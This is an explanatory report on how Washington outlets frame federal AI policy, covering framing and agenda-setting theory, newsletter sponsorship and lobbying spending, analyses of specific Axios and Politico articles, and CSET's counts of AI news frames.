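# How Washington Media Frame AI Policy, and What This Does to Public Understanding of AI Risk

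## What is a news frame, and who counts as the Washington elite?

Federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States covers the safety of powerful models, exports of computer chips, the effects of AI on jobs and children, and whether states may pass their own AI laws. Most Americans learn about these matters from the news, and much of that news starts in Washington. Some of it comes from outlets such as Politico, Axios, Punchbowl News and CQ Roll Call, whose journalists write mainly for people who make federal policy, lobby on it or report on it. Some also comes from the national dailies that officials and other journalists follow, chiefly The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal.

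Scholars of political communication were studying how news coverage might shape public opinion decades before AI became a political issue. They use four concepts that people often confuse. Framing concerns how a story presents an issue. Agenda setting concerns how coverage affects the importance people give an issue. Indexing concerns whose views journalists report, and elite cues concern whose lead the audience follows.

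### Frames

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that researchers used the word "frame" casually, and offered a definition. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. American reporters who covered foreign civil wars during the cold war often did all four. They presented the war as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned the rebels' aggression as godless, and suggested that the United States should support the other side. A frame need not perform all four functions, and many sentences in a news story perform none of them.

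Preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, is an example of how framing works in AI coverage. If Congress takes up a bill to preempt state AI laws, one reporter might describe it as removing a patchwork of state rules, and another as stripping away protections.

| Function | "Removing a patchwork" | "Stripping protections" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Companies face up to fifty different sets of rules | Residents lose safeguards that their states gave them |
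| Cause | State legislators who each write their own law | Companies that lobbied for the bill, and a Congress that offers nothing in its place |
| Moral judgment | Conflicting rules are wasteful, and unfair to small firms without lawyers | It is wrong to free firms from responsibility for harm to children or job applicants |
| Remedy | One national standard | Keep the state laws until Congress passes something as strong |

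Both reporters could get every fact right, and their stories would still differ, largely in what they leave out. The patchwork story includes nobody protected by a state law, and the other includes no small firm trying to comply with a dozen statutes. Entman held that such omissions can matter as much as what a story includes. Adding a few opposing facts does not fix the problem. A reporter can quote a critical state attorney general in the twelfth paragraph, satisfy the usual rules of objectivity, and still leave most readers with the patchwork frame. The word "patchwork" itself helps keep that frame in place, because once a term catches on, anyone who uses a different one risks sounding uninformed.

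People with opposing positions can use the same frame. A senator who wants a very strict national AI law can complain about the patchwork of state laws as sincerely as a lobbyist who wants no law at all. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about a frame that stresses public accountability, which could justify funding AI research for national security or banning government use of facial recognition. Some frames lean heavily one way. The same study describes a "social progress" frame, in which AI solves problems and improves life, and a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it runs out of control. Closer to federal policy, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, separates an innovation frame (AI as a source of growth), an ethics frame (AI as a source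 of bias, inequality and other social harms) and a competition frame (AI as a contest with China that America might lose, which journalists usually call a race).

The best-known demonstration that framing can change choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 72 percent chose the first. The researchers also described the same programs by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that no one would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 percent chose the first program.

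Those two descriptions are logically identical, so the wording alone changed people's opinions. News frames rarely work that way. The two preemption stories stress different considerations, and a reader who changes her mind after reading the other story may have found a reason she had not thought of. Researchers use the term "emphasis framing effect" for a change in opinion that comes from stressing some considerations over others without changing the facts. Druckman (2001) reviewed the research and found isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens generally use frames in a reasoned way. An experiment showing that a frame changes readers' opinions is therefore not enough to show that anyone misled them.

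Framing theory predicts large effects when readers see only one frame for a new, technical issue. People who know little about rival interpretations tend to use the one they are given. The effect should shrink when readers also see a competing frame or already hold a firm principle relevant to the issue.

### Agenda setting

Coverage can also change how important people think an issue is without changing their views on it, an effect called agenda setting. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) took the idea from Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about."

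Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether news coverage influences which issues voters consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then used the same categories to sort the answers and the campaign coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis on issues in major news items had a correlation of .967 with the emphasis among voters, where 1 would be a perfect match.

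That figure compares one group of voters with one body of coverage over a few weeks, so it cannot show whether journalists led voters, responded to them, or joined them in following the candidates. McCombs and Shaw said their correlations were consistent with agenda setting but did not prove it. Later researchers also made agenda setting harder to distinguish from framing. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what Entman meant by a frame.

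Entman used "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. In opinion research, it more often means how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, and it is best to keep the word for that meaning. Agenda setting predicts that the salience of AI will rise as coverage grows, but it does not predict more support for preemption or more opposition to it.

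### Indexing

*Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (Bennett, 1990) is still the natural starting point for explaining whose frames reach print. In it, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett suggested that journalists "index" the range of views they report to the range that prominent officials voice. Journalists can do this without orders from an editor. The rule is convenient, and they can defend it as democratic because voters chose many of those officials. When Bennett pressed the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw on why El Salvador had dropped out of the news, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress fell silent.

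Bennett tested the hypothesis on New York Times coverage from January 1983 to October 1986 of American aid to the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Of the 889 opinions on the policy in news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies and 139 from Americans outside government. Opposition on the paper's editorial and opinion pages rose and fell with opposition in Congress, with a correlation of .63 or .76 over 17 periods, depending on the measure.

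The hardest test came in 1986, when House opposition to aid for the contras gave way under a White House campaign that portrayed opponents as soft on communism. In Harris polls, an average of almost 60 percent of the public had opposed the policy. But opposition on the Times's opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range as Congress approved $100 million for the contras. The newspaper followed the shift among politicians even though the public had not changed its mind.

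This evidence covers one newspaper and one foreign policy fight. Bennett expected indexing to hold most firmly in military affairs, foreign policy, trade and macroeconomics, and less firmly where official opinion is in disarray. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a later study of news during a crisis with Libya, found a more complicated pattern, in which journalists looked abroad for critics of the dominant policy and gave some American elites far more room than others.

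AI policy falls on both sides of Bennett's line. Chips and competition with China belong to trade and defense, where Schiff describes a remarkable consensus between the parties. If indexing holds, reporters will seldom question the idea of a race, even if many of their readers would. Officials disagree on preemption, so reporters can be expected to include both camps' views. There are also some technical questions on which most officials have no view at all. Bennett's remarks about disarray suggest that outsiders can get into stories about these questions more easily until the parties settle on their positions.

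### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or expert that people use as a shortcut in forming an opinion. The political scientist John Zaller set out a theory of how cues work in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Its chapter *Information, predispositions, and opinion* describes every opinion as "a marriage of information and predisposition". The information comes mostly from strangers, since few people can watch Congress or a distant war in person. The predispositions are the values and loyalties people already have.

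Zaller called the mechanism the receive-accept-sample model. Its four axioms, as reproduced in Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (2020), are roughly as follows.

- People who engage more with an issue receive more messages about it.
- People resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- Ideas that came to mind recently are easier to retrieve.
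- When a pollster asks a question, people average over whatever considerations they can retrieve at that moment.

The last axiom explains why opinions on a new issue should be easy to influence. Suppose a respondent weighs all her considerations equally. If she holds nineteen about abortion, an article that adds one more supplies a twentieth of her next answer. If she holds two about AI regulation, the same article supplies a third, and more if she read it this morning. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most citizens have only a mix of partly consistent ideas, not ready-made attitudes as detailed as survey questions require. Few Americans are likely to have had a settled opinion on preemption before they were asked about it.

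The resistance axiom adds a second reason. A conservative who dislikes regulation and also distrusts large technology companies cannot tell from those values alone whether to support preemption, so she needs someone she trusts to tell her which side is hers. The theory predicts that opinion on AI will be loose and only weakly partisan until party leaders take opposite sides, and that the most attentive partisans will then divide first. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) shows the eventual result for older issues. In a 2008 survey, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on matters from taxes to abortion was widest among the best-informed voters.

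In the same essay, Zaller kept his core model but took back part of the original argument. He acknowledged that his 1992 book had neglected opinions that elites cannot easily shape, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He had also missed how often politicians act on "latent" opinion, which polls do not yet show but may surface later. John F. Kennedy, for example, believed in 1963 that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam, though no poll at the time showed so strong a public commitment. If politicians choose their cues by guessing what the public will want, they are sometimes following public opinion when they appear to lead it. Voters may also repeat a party line to a pollster without ever voting on it.

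This matters for AI because a worker who fears for her job, or a parent who has watched a child talk to a chatbot, has information that no journalist supplied, and perhaps a latent opinion that politicians have already noticed. The 1992 theory therefore fits opinion on the details of AI policy much better than it fits general unease about the technology.

### The Washington elite

"Elite" is both an insult and a technical term in American politics. In *Who's Elite and How the Answer Matters to Politics* (GW School of Media and Public Affairs, 2019), Entman observed that powerful factions compete to persuade citizens that their opponents are "the real elite". Entman also distinguished state elites, meaning politicians and party officials, from interest elites, the corporate, financial and other groups outside government that try to influence them.

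The Washington elite includes federal officials, members of Congress and their staff, lobbyists, think-tank analysts, and the executives and experts who regularly advise them. They have unusual influence over AI policy because the subject is complicated. Schiff borrows the phrase "board room politics" for the way officials and industry settle complex issues that get little public attention. Reframing such an issue so that more people see a stake in it can bring the public into the debate, which is one reason lobbyists fight over frames.

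Much confusion comes from treating policy insiders, AI company leaders and AI researchers as one group. Policy insiders work on federal policy for a living, and few of them build AI systems. AI company leaders run the firms that build these systems, and could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rules. AI researchers study or build the systems in universities, nonprofits and companies. Many of them never deal with Washington, so they are experts on AI but not part of the Washington elite. Some people belong to more than one group. For example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also a scientist with a Nobel Prize. Still, a survey of AI researchers is poor evidence of what congressional staff believe, and when a reporter writes that "experts" support a bill, readers need to know which of these groups the experts belong to.

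### Positions in the federal debate

Three positions dominate the federal debate in late 2026. Some people want to accelerate AI and preempt state laws that get in the way. The Trump White House and much of the technology industry argued for this in 2025. Others want to regulate harms that AI already causes or may soon cause, such as fraud, job loss and harm to children. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), a commentary by Daniel Castro, places progressive Democrats and populist Republicans in this group and cites the alliance between Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Castro contrasts them with a coalition of Democrats and Republicans who want faster adoption with some safeguards. A third group wants to guard against catastrophic risk, including existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or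 a permanent loss of human control. This group includes many AI safety researchers and nonprofits and some company leaders. Their proposals appear in both of Castro's camps, with pauses in development on the populist side and more federal money for safety research on the other.

This map also frames the debate, since Castro argues for the pro-innovation coalition and calls it "pragmatic". Third Way, a center-left think tank whose memo Castro criticizes, likewise presents its own position as the reasonable one. It divides the field into "Reckless Optimists" and "Reactionary Pessimists" and recommends a position between them.

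The alliances across party lines also weaken cue theory's predictions. A Republican who looks to trusted figures on the right will find some who want to speed up AI and others, like Bannon, who want to restrain it. While this lasts, party loyalty will not reliably predict what voters think about AI, and indexing should give readers a wider range of views than they would get if each party were united.

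### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of Washington coverage often complain that insiders frame AI policy for everyone else, and that the public ends up with the insiders' opinions. This complaint contains three separate claims.

Content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of features in a sample of texts, can test whether coverage has a Washington slant, but only by comparing it with a standard, such as local newspapers or the views of researchers. Finding that half of all stories mention China would not by itself show a slant. Entman warned against adding up positive and negative phrases as though a headline and a stray remark near the end counted the same.

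Another claim is that the slant changes what readers believe. Counting articles can't establish this, because readers may ignore a frame or disagree with it. Survey experiments, which show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers, are much better evidence. But they usually measure the effect of seeing one message once, while people who follow the news see many.

The hardest claim to test is that the resulting opinions differ from what the public would otherwise think. Entman imagined an issue with three possible frames that produce 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, and saw no way to identify the "real" figure without first agreeing on which frame is most accurate and fair. Nobody can poll an American public that has never heard anyone describe AI. The available substitutes, all indirect, are the views of people who follow little news, opinions that stay the same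 however a pollster words the question, and the judgments people reach after hearing several sides. Even a strong framing effect in an experiment would not settle this claim, because the frame may have moved readers toward the view they would have reached anyway with more time and information.

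## How do Washington outlets cover AI policy, and who pays for that coverage?

Politico, Axios, Punchbowl News and Semafor send free newsletters to congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other journalists. Companies that want something from the federal government pay to appear in them. Emily Jashinsky, a conservative journalist, explained why in The American Mind's *How the Beltway Media Machine Works*, using the example of fighter-jet billboards at a metro station near the Pentagon. Defense contractors put them up because some of the commuters work on the contracts.

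### A small audience at a high price

Robert Allbritton co-founded Politico and now owns another Washington outlet, The Star, which was called NOTUS until June 2026. He told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) for its profile *A Star Is Born* (2026) that his target audience is the eight to ten thousand people who make federal regulations. Advertisers pay heavily to reach them. By the time Allbritton sold Politico in 2021, sponsoring its Playbook newsletter for a week cost $300,000 on average, or $30 per reader for a sponsor who wanted to reach only ten thousand of its readers.

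Some outlets also sell subscriptions. Politico Pro sells detailed policy news to people who need it for their work, and The Rebooting's *The triumph of DC media* (2022) judged that Axios had not built anything as successful. Semafor, which launched in 2022, relies mainly on sponsors and events. Punchbowl sells both subscriptions and advertisements, the latter to companies and groups that want to influence policy. The Rebooting put its first-year revenue above $10 million, and by 2025 it was taking in more than $20 million a year, according to Feed Me's *Guest Lecture*, an interview with its co-founder Jake Sherman. Blaze Media's *'Disgusting': Did DC outlet take BRIBES for positive coverage?* recounted that Jashinsky had obtained what she described as a leaked price sheet, which listed a week of Punchbowl's email advertisements at $210,000.

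Events bring sponsors and policymakers into the same room. Punchbowl News' *Become a Sponsor* page offers sponsors a policy discussion with "a key figure in Washington" at which they can also speak, a series of conversations built around their priorities, and social gatherings. Outlets less than ten years old and other startups threw a dozen parties and events around the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026. Boeing and Amazon were among the sponsors, according to Axios' *Welcome to Washington's new media landscape* (2026). The Washington Post had spent $1 million on a brunch the year before, but held only a cocktail reception in 2026.

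### What policy insiders read

Two firms that advise clients on dealing with Washington published surveys of this audience in 2026. Avoq commissioned one and conducted it with Quadrant Strategies, which maintains a panel of policy insiders. Democratic insiders mostly read news sites, Republicans preferred newsletters, and those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement favored X and web searches. The most followed opinion leaders were the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein among Democrats, Sherman among Republicans and Elon Musk among MAGA insiders. Avoq's announcement doesn't include a sample size, so readers can't judge how reliable these rankings are. The rankings also don't measure trust, since a Senate aide may read Sherman every morning because her colleagues do.

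For the other survey, Penta Group polled 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and gave the results first to Axios. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put it level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The results do not show which news outlets these people trust, but they suggest that morning newsletters are not the only influence on their views. Some of the people who will write rules for AI companies now get background information from those companies' products.

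Both firms had a commercial interest in the results. Avoq's executives used the announcement to argue that clients need a "strategic blend" of communications and lobbying, which is what Avoq provides. The numbers are still worth considering, but the full questionnaires would help readers judge them.

### Sponsors and lobbyists

The most detailed figures on technology sponsorship are from 2021 and are out of date. Bully Pulpit Interactive, a public affairs firm, tracked the 50 companies that spent most on reaching Washington opinion leaders and found that they spent about $32 million on the capital's top newsletters between June and November. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber accounted for roughly 55 percent of the sponsorship money, or nearly $18 million if that percentage refers to the same $32 million. Axios published the data in *Big Tech spends millions on ads to sway D.C. leaders*, which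 acknowledged that Axios takes such advertising and noted that most of it promoted companies' reputations rather than positions on particular bills. That gave technology companies a steadier presence than industries that advertise only when a vote is near.

More recent evidence is patchier. CJR reported that big technology companies were commonly believed to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on public affairs advertising in recent years, but this was not a count. AI companies have joined in. According to Jashinsky, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sponsored Playbook in March 2026, just after its negotiations with the Pentagon had failed. The advertisements were mostly about children, learning and Claude's efficiency, and hardly mentioned defense. Axios (2026) disclosed that Anthropic also helped sponsor its AI+DC Summit, an annual conference on AI policy, that month, as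 did Build American AI, an advocacy group that campaigns for a single national AI law.

Lobbying is easier to measure because federal law requires lobbyists to report their income. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending. Opponents of AI companies also hired lobbyists. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, spent more than $1 million, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia.

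The total may be too low because it leaves out lobbyists whom companies employ directly. It may also be too high, because a firm that lists AI among several issues doesn't have to divide its income between them, and because the search terms ranged from "large language model" to "autonomous car" and "internet of things." A later Bloomberg analysis, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that the earlier analysis called a record for the last quarter of that year. The two analyses must have used different methods, or the data changed in between. Spending did grow, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

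AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the technology giants. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, records for both, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by midyear Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025. At the price on Punchbowl's leaked sheet, Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending would have bought less than eight weeks of email advertisements.

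### Does the money buy access, or change the copy?

The evidence that money buys access is strong because the outlets advertise that access. Axios promoted the invitation-only March summit with a program that listed senators, the sponsors' speakers and Axios reporters. At the summit, executives from the sponsoring companies spoke in segments called "View From the Top," which Axios wrote up under a label identifying them as sponsors' content. In June, Anthropic had a sponsor's segment at another Axios summit (2026), where cabinet-level officials also spoke.

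A famous company may not need to pay to appear at an outlet's event. Axios put Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark on stage with its own chief executive at the 2025 summit, although none of the sponsors was an AI developer (Axios, 2025). Sponsorship guarantees a slot, which is more useful to companies that reporters would not otherwise invite. People who can neither pay nor attract an invitation lose out. Jashinsky gives the example of a breakfast on internet safety that Meta pays to host, where journalists would meet executives and lobbyists but not the parents who say that Meta failed to protect their children.

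Industry groups can buy this kind of contact through trips as well as newsletters. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that were lobbying Congress to preempt state AI laws.

The evidence that sponsors change what reporters write is much weaker. Jashinsky's best document is a Punchbowl pitch deck that offered sponsors podcasts, events and "editorial deep dives" on a "mutually agreed upon topic." She calls this editorial influence for cash. The deck shows that a sponsor can help choose the subject of a product that looks much like journalism, but not that any sponsor altered a story in the daily newsletter. Jashinsky also quotes an unnamed reporter who worked for years at one of these outlets and thought that so much financial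 dependence "inevitably spills into the newsroom." The reporter was in a position to know, but this is one person's account and doesn't identify any affected story.

Critics made a similar complaint in 2021, when Punchbowl invited lobbyists to a free skybox event. According to Political Wire's *Does Punchbowl News Play by the Rules* (2021), the lobbyists' firms had lobbied on bills that Punchbowl was covering. Again the access was clear, but the critic could only raise "serious questions" about the coverage.

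Jashinsky's deeper argument, which she takes from Noam Chomsky, is that sponsors don't need to pressure reporters who already share their worldview. Outlets would hire and promote such people, and the reporters could honestly say that no advertiser had ever influenced them. This may well be true, but it is hard to check by looking for interference, because the theory predicts that none will be visible. A better test would compare an outlet's coverage of a company before and after the company became a sponsor, and compare both with its coverage of rivals that never sponsored it.

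### Two Axios articles about AI executives

Anthropic's money didn't buy it gentle treatment from Axios. In October 2026, seven months after the AI+DC Summit, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quoted an official who accused the company of "hiding the ball" over safety incidents. Maria Curi had been on the summit program as one of the outlet's reporters. One hostile article can't rule out subtler effects, but it counts against the charge that sponsors buy silence.

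The article focuses on the problems that AI founders' public statements cause for Washington policymakers. The headline includes the words "please shut up," and Curi reports that lawmakers, congressional staff and insiders in both parties wish the founders would stop talking and build their products safely. She writes that AI leaders, by dwelling on digital sentience and global catastrophe, are "turning an already complicated regulatory debate into an impossible moral panic." She faults them for not persuading Americans of AI's benefits the way a winning political campaign would, and she closes by advising chief executives to "do less."

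This is a nearly complete frame in Entman's terms. The problem is political trouble, the cause is executives who talk too much, the moral judgment is that they are out of touch, and the remedy is for them to say less. Curi never asks whether the warnings of catastrophe are true. If they are, telling the people who issue them to keep quiet is poor advice, however tiresome Congress finds them. She cites a poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society as evidence that the industry has failed to persuade the public, but it could equally be evidence of what voters want from Congress.

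Her own reporting also doesn't fit the advice well. The official who complained about Anthropic was annoyed that it had said too little, because Amodei met Trump in late September without disclosing incidents that affected government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. Two of the Democrats she quotes don't want quiet either. Representative Ro Khanna says that billionaires cannot be trusted to keep people safe, and Senator Chris Murphy wants his party to "go on offense" over jobs, children and data centers.

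In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* had judged the executives by a different standard, whether Congress would act on their ideas. OpenAI had proposed tax reform, more child care and perhaps a four-day workweek. Anthropic favored audits of AI's effect on jobs, stricter export controls and more government testing of AI systems. The article focuses on Congress's history of gridlock on technology policy, with little discussion of whether the proposals would work. It concludes that companies can propose sweeping plans that are unlikely to be adopted and still claim to have warned Washington. It gives no direct instructions, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, suggests trying the states, where the odds are better.

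Both headlines are about chief executives, but the natural readers are the people around them, such as a lobbyist deciding which bill to back or an aide wondering whether her boss should be seen with Sam Altman. Those readers can use information about feasibility and political risk, and it would be odd to blame a trade newsletter for supplying it. This becomes a problem when the same article reaches people with different needs, such as a parent or a machine-learning researcher, who might want to know first whether the danger is real.

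Such articles also reach readers of other outlets. On the day Curi's appeared, Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) repeated three short passages from it, about the political liability, the wish that founders would shut up, and the moral panic. It left out the safety incidents, so its readers got the frame without the facts that complicate it.

*AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), an October issue of the Axios AI+ newsletter, also treats substance as an obstacle to deal-making. It leads with another article by Curi, on researchers who challenge their employers over safety. The article describes them as "complicating negotiations with Washington" and gives much more space to their leverage than to their reasons. The format may encourage this, since the issue is billed as 1,250 words in four and a half minutes and uses bold labels such as "Why it matters"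 and "The bottom line" that steer readers toward a quick verdict. Three articles, all from one outlet and at least two by the same reporter, are far too few to characterize Washington coverage as a whole.

### Politico and the fellows in Congress

The *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism* records a 2023 series by Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, about the influence of nonprofits concerned with AI safety. Many of these nonprofits have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry about existential risk.

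The October article concerned Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports Politico's finding that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

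Politico went further and tied the fellows to a network that was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks." Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from immediate harms, where rules would cost technology companies more. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reported that one critic, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few large firms able to comply with it. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of one of those firms, OpenAI.

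The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship. He said Horizon's staff had started the program as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own organization, and he denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon argued that government lacked technical knowledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* described its aim as a "pipeline of tech-savvy public servants," most of them with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Some effective altruists complained that the reporting made ordinary grants sound sinister.

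They had a point about the tone. Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had published its grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows and had told applicants on its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page that they might work in congressional offices. Still, few voters read a foundation's website, and a senator's constituents have a fair interest in knowing who pays the aide who briefs him on AI.

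Politico documented the placements well, but the claim that they moved existential risk ahead of other concerns needs different evidence, such as what the fellows wrote, or how their offices' priorities compared with those of similar offices without a fellow. Blumenthal doesn't fit the theory well, because he was also a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which addressed existing harms. OpenAI's interests also diverged from those of the safety advocates. Its president, Greg Brockman, later became one of the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry.

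That December, Politico reported that technology companies were also paying for congressional fellows. Microsoft and Google were among the companies that supported AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. This weakens the idea that a single network has a hold on Congress, but supports the more general worry that Congress depends on outside experts it does not pay, and that their funders can choose what kind of expert it gets.

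### Grants for AI journalism

Philanthropists also pay for some journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has received money from Open Philanthropy, places reporters in newsrooms and supports them with grants. This money is tied more directly to the coverage than advertising is, because it pays for the reporter. The objection is that a foundation worried about existential risk will end up financing stories about it, even if it never sees a draft, because it can back people who already share its concerns. Jashinsky makes the same argument about corporate sponsors, with the politics reversed. The defense is that editors at the host newsroom still assign and check the stories, and that newsrooms short of money would otherwise leave a technical subject to reporters with little time to learn it, or to the companies' press offices.

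Neither side can settle this by pointing to the grants, just as Punchbowl's critics can't settle their case by pointing to its sponsors. The published work is better evidence. In 2026, *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, published in the Tarbell Center's AI policy newsletter, Transformer, argued that Congress should build its own expertise and rely less on industry briefings and outside fellows. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for fellows of this kind.

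## Which frames and risks dominate national coverage of AI?

Several research teams have sorted thousands of national news articles about AI, some by frame and some by the risks they mention. One of the earliest large counts, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ends in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it can serve as a baseline for later work. It also lists Politico and CQ Roll Call separately, which later studies rarely do.

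### The Competition frame before ChatGPT

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and 3,207 of these, or 2.6 percent, used at least one of four frames. The Competition frame, which presents AI as a race between governments or companies, was the most common, occurring 1,702 times. World Without Work, in which AI replaces human labor, occurred 688 times. Economic Gold Rush, in which AI creates great wealth, occurred 670 times, and Killer Robots, about weapons that choose their own targets, occurred 480 times. An article that used two frames counted once for each.

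The researchers had labeled 10,000 articles for an earlier project and used that experience to write search rules that a computer could apply to millions more. An article counted toward Competition if it mentioned AI within 20 characters (about three or four words) of a term such as "arms race," "battle," "rivalry" or "Sputnik." Most of the other rules were looser. An article usually counted toward Killer Robots if it mentioned AI and also contained any phrase from a list.

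Rules like these are fast, and other researchers can rerun them, but they are crude. The Killer Robots list included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity," so an article about AI causing human extinction counted as one about weapons. It also included "ban" near a mention of AI, so a story about banning facial recognition software could count too. The search also treated articles that discussed a frame the same as articles that used it. One of CSET's own examples of Competition is a CBS News passage about tensions "stoking the narrative" of an arms race, in which the reporter keeps some distance from the idea.

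Even so, the counts for individual outlets give a rough first look at Washington.

| Source | Competition | World Without Work | Killer Robots | Economic Gold Rush | All four | Competition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 32 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 42 | 76% |
| CQ Roll Call | 20 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 62 | 32% |
| The New York Times | 105 | 79 | 121 | 7 | 312 | 34% |
| All sources | 1,702 | 688 | 480 | 670 | 3,540 | 48% |
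| All sources except press-release services | 1,193 | 610 | 444 | 369 | 2,616 | 46% |

Competition made up about three-quarters of Politico's total but only a third of CQ Roll Call's, almost the same share as at The New York Times, so the two Washington outlets didn't share a typical way of framing AI. The numbers are small, though. Politico's 42 uses over nine years average fewer than five a year, and one reporter covering China and technology could account for many of them. CQ Roll Call's Killer Robots total may partly reflect its coverage of defense bills, since CSET's list also included the word "autonomy" and the number of a Pentagon directive.

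These shares describe only the stories that used a frame. The Times published about 3 percent of all the AI articles, or some 3,800, and used one of the four frames an estimated eight times per hundred articles, almost three times the average for all sources. The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post are missing because CSET searched the LexisNexis database, which did not carry them.

CSET concluded that Competition was the dominant frame of the period. About 30 percent of its uses (509 of 1,702) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, but Competition still ranks first without them. It would still lead by almost two to one if four investment sites (Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha and Investor's Business Daily) were also excluded. Press releases supplied a larger share, 45 percent, of the uses of Economic Gold Rush. Without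 them that frame drops from third place to last, so companies themselves seem to have written much of the period's optimism about AI.

A more serious problem is that CSET's Competition frame is much broader than the race frame that worries critics of Washington coverage. It covered a "battle for talent" between two software firms as well as a contest between the United States and China. Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organization. AI companies made up 36 percent of all the organizations they mentioned, and the US government 17 percent. Readers therefore cannot tell from the frame's 1,702 uses how many articles were about China.

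CSET also compared the competition frame with only three others of its own choosing. More than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four. Many of those articles were product advertisements or mentioned AI only in passing, but others used frames that CSET had not searched for. CSET named bias and surveillance as subjects for future work, so its comparison did not include anything like Schiff's ethics frame.

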